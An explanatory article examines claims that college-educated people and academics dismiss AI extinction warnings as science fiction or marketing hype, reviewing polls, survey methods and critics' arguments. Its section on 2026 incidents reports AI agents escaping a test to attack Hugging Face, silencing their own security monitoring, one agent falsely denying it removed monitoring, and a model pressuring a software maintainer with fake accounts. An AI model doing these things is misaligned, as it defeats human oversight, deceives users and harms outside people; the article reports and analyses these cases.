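# Education and the dismissal of AI extinction warnings as science fiction or marketing hype

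## What the claim says and what would show it

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause the death of all humans. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. Its signatories agreed that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and they put it in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. Leaders of Meta did not sign. Professors who study climate, pandemics and nuclear technology did, so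 a claim that academics dismiss the warnings can only be about what proportion of them do.

The CAIS sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't explain how the deaths would happen. One possible cause is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Stone (2025) reported another from Bengio, that a terrorist could use an AI tool trained in virology to start a pandemic.

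People who reject extinction warnings often give one of two reasons. The first is that the warnings come from films and novels rather than evidence. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), written by a researcher after ten years in the field, describes how colleagues were quick to write outsiders off as ignorant and call their worries science fiction. The second is that the warnings help AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful. "Doomsaying is great marketing", the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023. He knew many of the people who had signed the warnings and thought most were sincerely afraid, but he argued that their fear also happened to suit the industry. In 2021, Lee Vinsel had coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a technology's sales claims but presents them as dangers.

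Someone who calls the warnings hype may still be very worried about AI. Calo's own list of present harms includes biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and a growing demand for energy. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna attacked "end-of-days hype" in their Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They also described wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, and wanted regulators to act on all of it. If a pollster asked Bender, Hanna and Calo "How concerned are you about AI?", all three would presumably answer near the top of the scale, but a question that general would not show what they think about extinction.

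### Four claims in one

The popular claim is that college-educated people, and academics above all, dismiss extinction warnings as science fiction or marketing hype, while people with less schooling find them credible. Dan Kagan-Kans came close to this claim in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay about left-wing intellectuals. He wrote that the closer one gets to academia, the more common is the view that chatbots merely autocomplete text and that the AI boom is a con. He traced the view to a few critical academics, chiefly Bender, and described how magazines and social media repeat it, sometimes without attribution. His evidence is quotations and interviews. He did not compare answers by education, and he was writing mostly about what AI can do rather than whether it could kill everyone.

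The popular claim bundles together four statements, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that, among the general public, people without a four-year degree believe extinction warnings more than people with one. The education gap is the difference between the two groups' answers to a question. To establish it, a pollster has to ask both groups the same question about extinction at the same time and find a gap too large to be explained by sampling error, and other pollsters have to find it too. The size of the gap matters as much as its direction. If 30 percent of people without degrees and 24 percent of graduates thought extinction likely, the education gap would be real, but most people in both groups would be unconvinced, which doesn't fit the description "the educated dismiss it and everyone else believes it". Graduates also differ from other adults in age, party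 and use of AI, and any of these might produce the gap even if education has little effect.

The claim is also about why graduates dismiss the warnings. Even if they disbelieve more often than other people, they may do so because they expect engineers to keep control of their machines, or because they think the danger is centuries away. To find out, researchers would need to ask an open-ended question and sort the answers into themes, since a list of ready-made reasons would suggest "it's just hype" to people who had never thought of it. They would also need to question disbelievers without degrees. If those people mention Terminator and marketing just as often, those two reasons have no special connection with college.

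Academics make up such a small share of graduates that they could be overwhelmingly dismissive without noticeably changing the national figures for graduates. They should instead be compared with other people who have similar degrees, but such comparisons are hard to find. The closest is Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 that Soares gave about his book arguing for the danger. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the 25 with an academic affiliation did not differ significantly from the other 64 on any measure. This is weak evidence against the claim. Only eight of the 25 were faculty or academic researchers, and the rest were students and staff. With groups this small, answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by more than about 20 percentage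 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Nearly everyone in the room also took the subject seriously already, with 93 percent agreeing with the CAIS sentence before the talk. Dismissive academics, if there are many, presumably did not attend.

The remaining statement is that critics' essays and books cause educated readers to dismiss the warnings. Finding that dismissive people have read Bender would not establish this, since people who are already sceptical may seek her out. Kagan-Kans's essay itself includes a rival explanation from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. He suggests that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, in part because the computing power is there, so those who stay in universities are more sceptical. If so, academia could become more dismissive without anyone changing their mind.

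An experiment could separate persuasion from sorting. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a critique, an extinction warning or something irrelevant, then ask everyone the same questions. A team that included the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich ran a similar experiment with texts about AI risk, to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Texts about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats, but people were still more concerned about present problems. Using critiques instead of warnings would test the causal statement directly. Kestin and Soares's before-and-after comparison could not have done so, even with a different speaker, because they had no group that skipped the talk. They also acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing it.

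### Belief, worry, priority and support for regulation

The claim depends on what counts as "believing" a warning, and pollsters have measured at least four different things. Belief is a judgment that extinction from AI is likely, or has some stated probability. Worry is a feeling, and people can worry about something improbable or not worry about something they fully expect. Priority is how people rank the risk against other problems. Support for regulation is a view about what governments should do.

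Ruth, an invented poll respondent, is a pharmacist with a four-year degree. Asked whether AI is likely to cause human extinction this century, she says no; if she had to give a number, it would be 3 percent. She hardly ever worries about it, but she thinks reducing the risk should be a global priority, because a 3 percent chance of everybody dying seems far too high to her. The two issues that matter most to her when she votes are rent and health care, not AI. She would certainly back a law that made companies test their most powerful systems before release.

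Ruth counts as an educated person who dismisses extinction warnings if we go by her first two answers, but as a believer if we go by her answer to the question about global priority, which is more or less the CAIS sentence. Her answers are consistent. Two pollsters could each ask a thousand people like her a different one of these questions and publish opposite headlines about what graduates think.

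Real samples divide similarly. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities asked American adults about the CAIS sentence in June 2023. They estimated that 59 percent agreed with it, although half would have put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15 percent or less. The mismatch can also run the other way, with high belief and low priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction likely, while 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

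The CAIS sentence is also hard to interpret because it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up from Rethink Priorities, raises the possibility that people disagree with the sentence because they reject the comparison, yet still regard the risk from AI as large in absolute terms. One respondent who disagreed wrote "Not sure the risks are all equivalent", which does not show whether they dismissed the danger.

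Support for regulation is an even weaker sign that someone believes the warnings. Elsey and Moss cautioned that people who agree with the CAIS sentence may not back specific policies, and that others may back the policies without agreeing that AI is as serious as a pandemic. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A person could easily sign the 2023 CAIS sentence but not this one. Attention to warnings also does not seem to create demand for laws by itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, says the CAIS statement drew more public and media attention than any similar effort, but finds little strong evidence that it increased public interest in regulating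 AI.

### How to read a poll

Most of the evidence about education comes from opinion polls, and three terms are enough to follow it.

In a weighted sample, some people's answers count for more than others'. Pollsters weight because certain kinds of people are easier to reach. Suppose 62 percent of a country's adults have no four-year degree, but only half of a poll's respondents lack one. The pollster multiplies each of their answers by 1.24 and each graduate's answer by 0.76, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, published *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters weighted by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents had passed attention checks.

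The margin of error describes how far a poll's result may be from the true figure because the pollster surveyed a sample instead of everyone. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that with a margin of plus or minus 3 points, a pollster who ran the same survey 100 times could expect about 95 of the results to fall within 3 points of the true figure. A simple random sample of 1,067 people has that margin. The margin covers only chance error, not errors from slanted questions or from groups that never answer polls, which can be much larger.

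Weighting widens the margin of error because the result depends more on fewer people. AIPI reported a margin of 4.2 points for its poll of 1,007 voters, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1. If weighting accounts for the whole difference, the design effect, which is the factor by which weighting increases the variance, is about 1.85, and the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 voters.

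A crosstab (short for cross-tabulation) is a table that splits a poll's answers by group, such as education, age or party. It can show an education gap, but it is also the easiest part of a poll to misread, because each column covers only part of the sample and so has a larger margin of error. *Measuring Sub-Group Preferences* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the example of a statewide poll of 1,000 adults. The margin of error was 3 points for the whole sample, 5 for the 400 Republicans, 9 for the 120 African Americans and 18 for the 30 Asian respondents.

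Suppose a poll of 1,000 people includes 400 graduates and 600 people without degrees. The margin of error is roughly 5 points for the graduates and 4 for the others. The margin for the gap between them is larger, because both figures can be off at once. For two separate groups, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, here √(5² + 4²), or a little over 6 points. With a design effect like the one in AIPI's poll, it grows to nearly 9. So if 30 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other call extinction likely in a single poll of this size, the gap could be due to chance. A gap of 12 points would be hard to explain that way.

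AAPOR advises journalists not to report on groups of fewer than 100 respondents without a compelling reason and expert advice. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 adults will include only a handful of college teachers, so anyone who wants to know what academics think has to survey academics.

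## The science-fiction argument and the replies to it

People who dismiss extinction warnings as science fiction rarely write out their reasoning, but their argument is roughly that the warnings describe machines that become smarter than their makers and turn on them, a story almost everybody knows from films. The best-known example is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network named Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. Screenwriters made the story up, so, the argument goes, people who find the warnings credible got their belief from films, and nobody else has a reason to share it.

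The argument seldom takes up more than a sentence in print. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three professors at Montreal universities and a Google vice president, opened a Noema magazine essay by calling extinction by superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline". National Geographic noted that some people dismiss the scenario as science fiction and quoted the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who does not find the argument for it "plausible in the slightest".

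AI researchers were dismissing extinction warnings before ChatGPT. *Facing AI extinction* traces this habit to the field's past disappointments. By 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers worked on narrow tasks such as self-driving cars and no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. The author had assumed that colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but came to think the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. This is one researcher's recollection, but if it is right, experts could dismiss the warnings without having examined them.

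Journalists continue to associate extinction warnings with films. Victor Tangermann began *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* by asking whether AI will destroy everyone "like Skynet". This is Beirut, a Lebanese news site, used "The Terminator" as the heading for the part of its explainer on how machines might physically kill people. Sceptical articles also use such imagery. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026) told VentureBeat's readers that he worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, but the picture above his article shows a robot staring at knives.

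### What films do to people's beliefs

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported on a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 percent wrote about computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues suspected that films were partly responsible for the robot answers, since films usually give AI a body. They feared that people who picture AI as robots would worry about robots with guns and overlook problems such as biased algorithms.

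Only 14 of the 622 answers mentioned fiction, and only two named *The Terminator*. These counts probably understate the influence of films, because people can absorb an image without remembering where they saw it, and because the question was about what AI is, not what it might do. The researchers thought the number too small to support a conclusion.

They also showed everyone eight hopes and fears about AI. The one closest to loss of control was that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of all respondents, 44 percent had heard this idea before, 30 percent thought it likely to come true and 16 percent thought it unlikely. Recognition was 47 percent in the upper British social grades, whose members tend to have more education and income, and 39 percent in the lower grades. This difference surprised Cave and colleagues, because tabloids push the idea hard and often print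 a picture of the Terminator robot beside harmless AI news. It also weakens the view that films and tabloids have planted the idea mainly among people with less schooling. But people can know an idea and reject it, and the researchers reported no breakdown by social grade of how likely people thought it was.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a national survey of Americans to test whether watching science fiction is associated with attitudes to AI. Brewer's university, the University of Delaware, described results from a survey of 1,900 adults in March 2020. Among people who often watched science fiction, 67 percent wanted more AI development, compared with 55 percent of those who never watched it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society than to harm it. People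 who like technology probably choose to watch films about it, so the gap doesn't show that films make anyone fonder of AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that viewers simply absorb fear of AI from films. Other surveys have linked viewing to fear of robots. A Hungarian review of the research, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concluded that the effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

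This work doesn't settle whether watching science fiction predicts belief that AI will cause human extinction. Researchers have mostly measured support for AI or fear of it, and no study seems to have asked the same people what they watch and how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone. Such a study would have trouble finding many people who haven't seen the films. In a 2016 CBS News poll cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. So most people who dismiss the warnings have seen the same films as most people who believe them. For films to explain an education gap, people without degrees would have to watch more of them or take them more literally, and these surveys don't show either.

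### Warnings older than the film

Even if films did explain why some people believe the warnings, the warnings could still be true. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and a year later conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. Anyone who dismissed the atomic bomb in 1940 because it came from a novel would have been wrong. Wells also wrote about time travel and a Martian invasion, so appearing in fiction is not evidence for an idea either, and physicists had to work out which of his inventions were possible.

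Someone who expects machines to revolt only because he saw it happen in a film when he was twelve should become less sure once he notices this. But someone with other reasons can ignore the point. The science-fiction argument therefore succeeds only if there are no other reasons, and people were giving such reasons long before 1984.

In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing, who had laid the mathematical foundations of computing, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal Science in 1960 that a machine may work so much faster than its operators that it finishes before they understand what it is doing and want to stop it. He concluded that they had better be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In 1965 the mathematician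 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every intellectual task could therefore design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

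The warnings predate *The Terminator*, but earlier fiction could have influenced them. Turing pointed his audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines because they fear being overtaken by them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill all but one human. Wiener drew on the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. Good remarked that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Unlike screenwriters, Turing, Wiener and Good gave reasons for their warnings, which a reader can check without having seen or read any of the stories.

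### Distorted pictures and missing evidence

A modest version of the science-fiction reading is that films distort what people picture when they hear a warning. This is very plausible, and people who issue warnings complain about it too. Yoshua Bengio told National Geographic that he does not expect machines to cross a threshold into sentience, as they do in films. He expects their abilities to keep developing unevenly, so there may never be a single moment when they match people. Wiener's argument also requires only a fast machine with the wrong purpose, not one that is conscious or hates anybody.

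The strong version of the argument is that only fiction supports the warnings. Gerald Pallor gave its most interesting form in *AI Apocalypse*, a newsletter essay attacking Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He says they smuggle "a science-fiction model of mind" into an argument about computing. On his account, they observe that computing power is growing fast and conclude that machines will become strategic and autonomous, as though more processing naturally produced a mind. Unlike the remark about Hollywood, this objection identifies a premise that could be false.

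Pallor's own case against the premise is weaker. He appeals to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. That limit applies to every computer, including a very dangerous one, and a machine can outwit people without solving every problem. Turing, who wrote the proof, still expected machines to take control. A better test of the premise is how AI systems behave when they have a goal and some freedom to pursue it.

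### The incidents of 2026

This is Beirut's explainer reported that imagining how machines might doom humanity was often left to philosophy and science fiction, because machines with a goal of self-preservation did not yet exist. The argument changed in July 2026. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Loreben Tuquero (2026) said the incident sounded like a science-fiction film but had happened.

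Critics objected to the way people told the story. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio listed decisions by OpenAI's staff that made the attack possible. They had switched off the models' safeguards, left an indirect route to the internet open, and let the run go unmonitored. They had also set 898 puzzles, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the puzzles the models discussed with each other, 93 percent came from those 198. Karl Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, quoted Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, who said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised the habit of describing the agents as if they were people. Her example was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who took the incident very seriously but made it sound more like a film by finding three successive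 "AI civilisations" in the incident reports.

These objections mostly concern blame and vocabulary. Salvaggio thought the models' actions were "still worth worrying about". But his list limits what the July attack can show, since a model told to hack, with its safeguards off, is a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use.

OpenAI's October account is more useful because the agents were doing routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was making a repair on 3 October when it switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent, which was moving a program to a new system, had removed the program's monitoring to make the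 program match a reference version. That agent then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Nothing in this account suggests that either agent wanted to escape or harm anyone, and two cases without a total number of runs are not enough to estimate how often agents do this. The account matters because people can correct a system only if they know what it is doing. Here the agents disabled the means of finding out, and one gave a false answer when its own answer would have been the next best source of information.

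The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) July test was closer to the Hugging Face case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute said that no real-world harm resulted, but called the incident serious.

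For the October report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who belonged to the test. An innocent mistake would explain that, but the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So the test conditions explain how the model was able to attack real people, but they don't fully explain why it did.

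David Krueger, an AI researcher, had already declared the debate over rogue AI won in March, writing in Fortune (2026) that it "can now be laid to rest". This was after three smaller incidents, including one in which an agent at Meta kept deleting a safety director's emails while she told it to stop. If the debate is about whether AI agents ever disregard their instructions, he is right. But for AI to cause extinction, the systems would have to be far more capable, people would have to be unable to stop them, and the systems would need some means of killing everyone. Michael Vermeer disputed the last of these conditions in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), arguing that "a little math" shows how hard extinction would be to bring about. None of the 2026 incidents refutes this argument. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the Hugging Face attack the clearest warning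 shot so far. He meant that AI was approaching levels of agency and intelligence at which it might become catastrophically dangerous, which is a more careful claim than Krueger's.

Some people accept that the incidents happened but blame science fiction for them. When Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, posted about the incidents on Bluesky, a user named Geoff replied that the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was dismayed by how many educated people seemed to dismiss the danger, though he was judging from replies and didn't know how educated the people were. He agreed that training data probably influences what models do. But he argued that people should worry more if stories about rogue machines help to produce them, and that a company under attack will hardly care where the attacker got the idea. Geoff's explanation would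 be more reassuring if developers could remove the behaviour by leaving such stories out of the training data, but that would be a reason to try doing so, not to dismiss the warning.

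## The marketing-hype argument and the replies to it

The other common reason for dismissing extinction warnings is the belief that they work as advertisements for AI. Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he was not writing about extinction.

Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, welcomed most critical writing about technology but objected to a kind that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype". Start-ups, their publicists and boosters such as Elon Musk claim that AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering or blockchain will soon transform society. The critics he had in mind accept these predictions but make them frightening, as though covering the start-ups' press releases with "hellscapes".

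Vinsel's main examples came from criticism of social media. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, whose main speaker is the former Google employee Tristan Harris, portray technology companies as able to predict and steer what people do. He complained that such critics offer too little evidence that the companies have this power. A company that sells advertising has a reason to exaggerate how well its advertising works, and critics who believe the exaggeration spread it for free.

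The marketing-hype argument is about evidence, so it works only against claims made without it. Someone who has measured a technology's effects and found them harmful isn't relying on hype, even if the company boasts about the same effects.

### From social media to extinction

On 15 February 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay on Twitter as an "excellent paper". LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has long disagreed with them about extinction. He described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". His summary did not mention extinction, but it was easier to use against extinction warnings than Vinsel's original, because it accused critics of imagining dangers rather than of exaggerating what technology can do. LeCun was an awkward ally for Vinsel because Meta owns Facebook, one of the companies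 that *The Social Dilemma* is about.

The news site Vice made the connection to extinction in a podcast interview with Vinsel. The introduction mentioned an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, which "fires all the nukes or turns us all into paperclips". The paperclips come from a thought experiment about a machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and converts everything into them. Vinsel himself continued to criticise scholars. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of an essay he wrote in 2024, describes his irritation with progressive academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology but prefer to study the latest hyped inventions. Too few people use these inventions for them to be causing those harms, in his view.

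By October 2026 some writers were using "criti-hype" in a different sense. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British anti-AI campaign Pull the Plug, defined it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". In Vinsel's essay, outsiders help a company without meaning to by repeating its boasts, whereas Jones describes a company criticising itself in order to boast. Jones's version is a claim about intentions, which are much harder to establish, and other critics avoid making it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour used Vinsel's definition and said he didn't doubt the good faith of the people giving the warnings.

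### Where the critiques appeared

Critics replied to the CAIS statement within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote for the AI education site fast.ai, pointed out that pandemic, war and climate change were already happening. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023, told scientists that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it encourages investment. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* publicised a paper by academic ethicists, who blamed industry leaders, and the reporters who invite their predictions, for monopolising the discussion.

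Longer treatments followed in 2025. Bender and Hanna expanded their case against hype into a book, *The AI Con*. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. People often cite the two together, but the essay is mainly a forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Someone could accept this forecast and still think that every executive who issues a warning is sincere.

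*Research as Resistance* (Sramek and Yatani, 2025) also makes the commercial argument, telling researchers who study how people use computers that talk of an AI takeover attracts more attention and investment to the technology. It warns that academics benefit from hype too, through publications, grants and jobs. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), three members of a group called Hype Studies discuss how executives, journalists and politicians pass hype along. One of them, the political scientist Jascha Bareis, admits that criticising a sensational claim gives it more attention, a problem the group hasn't solved.

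The largest wave came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger's post had 37.2 million views. Critics replied within days in Jacobin, the Intercept, Zeteo and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, and in October in Prospect and Fortune.

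Most readers of *Nature* are scientists. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, and Prospect, a British monthly about politics and ideas, probably also have a high proportion of readers with degrees, though that is a guess from their contents. The warnings, by contrast, went out on television. Coxon appeared with Anderson Cooper and on PBS, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". If graduates read more magazines of this kind than other people do, they would more often see a rebuttal along with the warning, which could produce an education gap. To test this, a pollster would have to ask people where they had heard about the danger as well as whether they believed in it. Even then, some people would have seen both sides in the same place, as Zeteo's readers did when it published a warning from Nate Soares the day before a critique by the writer Paris Marx.

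Critics argue that extinction warnings exaggerate what AI can do, distract people from harm it is already causing, and help companies sell it. A critic can hold one of these views without the others.

### Do warnings help sales?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gave the clearest account of how a warning could work as an advertisement. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, pointed to the enormous cost of AI and the uncertainty about how it will make money. Investors need to believe that the technology is worth trillions of dollars, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning that AI could end civilisation implies that it can also do routine work such as answering email. Serazio allowed that the risks may be real and that Coxon may not intend to sell anything, but a sincere warning can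 still promote the technology.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of extinction talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He writes that every time somebody screams that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Timing alone can't settle whether the warnings brought in the money, because the models also improved quickly and won many customers over the same years, which gave investors other reasons to pay. A better test would show investors or customers the same company with and without a warning from its chief executive and compare how much they were willing to spend.

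Serazio's own research gives a little evidence on the other side. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies pay to tell viewers that AI can organise a book club or help with a child's fan letter. This suggests they don't expect fear to win over households, though investors might respond differently.

If warnings sell AI, the people who sell it should want to give them, but in September 2026 they were divided. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months large numbers of AI agents working together could seize control of the internet if companies didn't spend more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly backed him (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic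 boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, whose chips all of these companies need. He told CBS that the chance of the world ending by 2030 was zero and called the warnings irresponsible (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had published 6,500 words in August about the bright future that AI would bring.

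Huang's position is hard to explain if extinction warnings are good for business. When a warning persuades someone to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, some of that money is likely to be spent on chips from Huang's company, Nvidia. Yet he accuses the people giving the warnings of ulterior motives, so one of the industry's richest men shares the marketing-hype view with its critics on the left.

A more careful version of the premise is that each company tells the story that suits it. Alistair Barr of Business Insider argued this in a column summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *科技巨头向你兜售AI末日或AI助手，别忘了他们都在做生意* (2026) (roughly, "Tech giants are selling you AI doom or AI assistants; don't forget they are all doing business"). Barr pointed out that a slowdown that applies to everyone helps whoever is ahead and gives the leaders an excuse if their models disappoint. Zuckerberg was about to promote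 a new assistant and had no reason to slow down. Martindale described a similar pattern in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026), in which the leading Western developers supported restraint, while companies that favour open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much less keen.

The pattern fits Barr's explanation, but it would also appear if the people with the strongest models were the first to see alarming behaviour in them. Barr didn't think commercial motives made either side's arguments irrelevant, and they can't, because both sides have them. If Amodei's interests are a reason to discount his warning, Huang's are a reason to discount his reassurance, and the listener still has to judge whether the danger is real.

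Some of the warnings come from people with no AI company to promote. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) noted that the signatories of the CAIS statement included more than 100 AI professors. Soares runs a non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wants companies to stop. None of them is wholly disinterested. Hinton's reputation rests on the technology, Soares has a bestselling book, and Marcus estimates that organisations worried about extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars. But donors who fund efforts to stop AI aren't buying it, so this incentive differs from the one in Serazio's argument.

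The headline on Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* introduces the extinction scenario as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". But Ball's list of people who told it earlier includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI, and Turing, Wiener and Good gave their reasons for concern decades before there was an AI industry. Ball has a better point about deference, which is that he thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so interviewers ask a researcher like Coxon how frightened they should be and forget to ask how he knows. Marcus makes the same complaint. Building a model gives someone knowledge of how it behaves, but it doesn't make them an expert on pandemics, war or how governments respond to emergencies.

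Coxon wrote in his posts that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. People exaggerating a danger to sell a product would sound more afraid in public than in private. Coxon's is one former employee's account, and it can't show what any particular executive thinks, but Marcus, who considers the 2030 scenario absurd, also concluded that at least some people at these companies believe it.

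The fast.ai essay argued that industry leaders who really thought their current systems might wipe everyone out should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The usual answer, which Seymour sets out and distrusts in Jacobin, is that less careful people would build the technology anyway. This answer may be self-serving or wrong, but someone who believed it would both warn about the technology and build it, as Amodei does, so his behaviour doesn't show that he is pretending. The fast.ai argument is also about current systems, and the CAIS sentence doesn't claim that those can kill everyone.

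Some versions of the argument allow no counterexample. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines an essay in which Amodei explains why he usually talks about AI's risks and not its benefits. He says he worries that companies praising their own products sound like propagandists, and that he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets. The paper treats these remarks as "one more performance of reasonableness" that makes his predictions more credible. The essay may have that effect on readers. But if praising AI, warning about it and criticising hype all count as hype, nothing Amodei says could be evidence against the argument.

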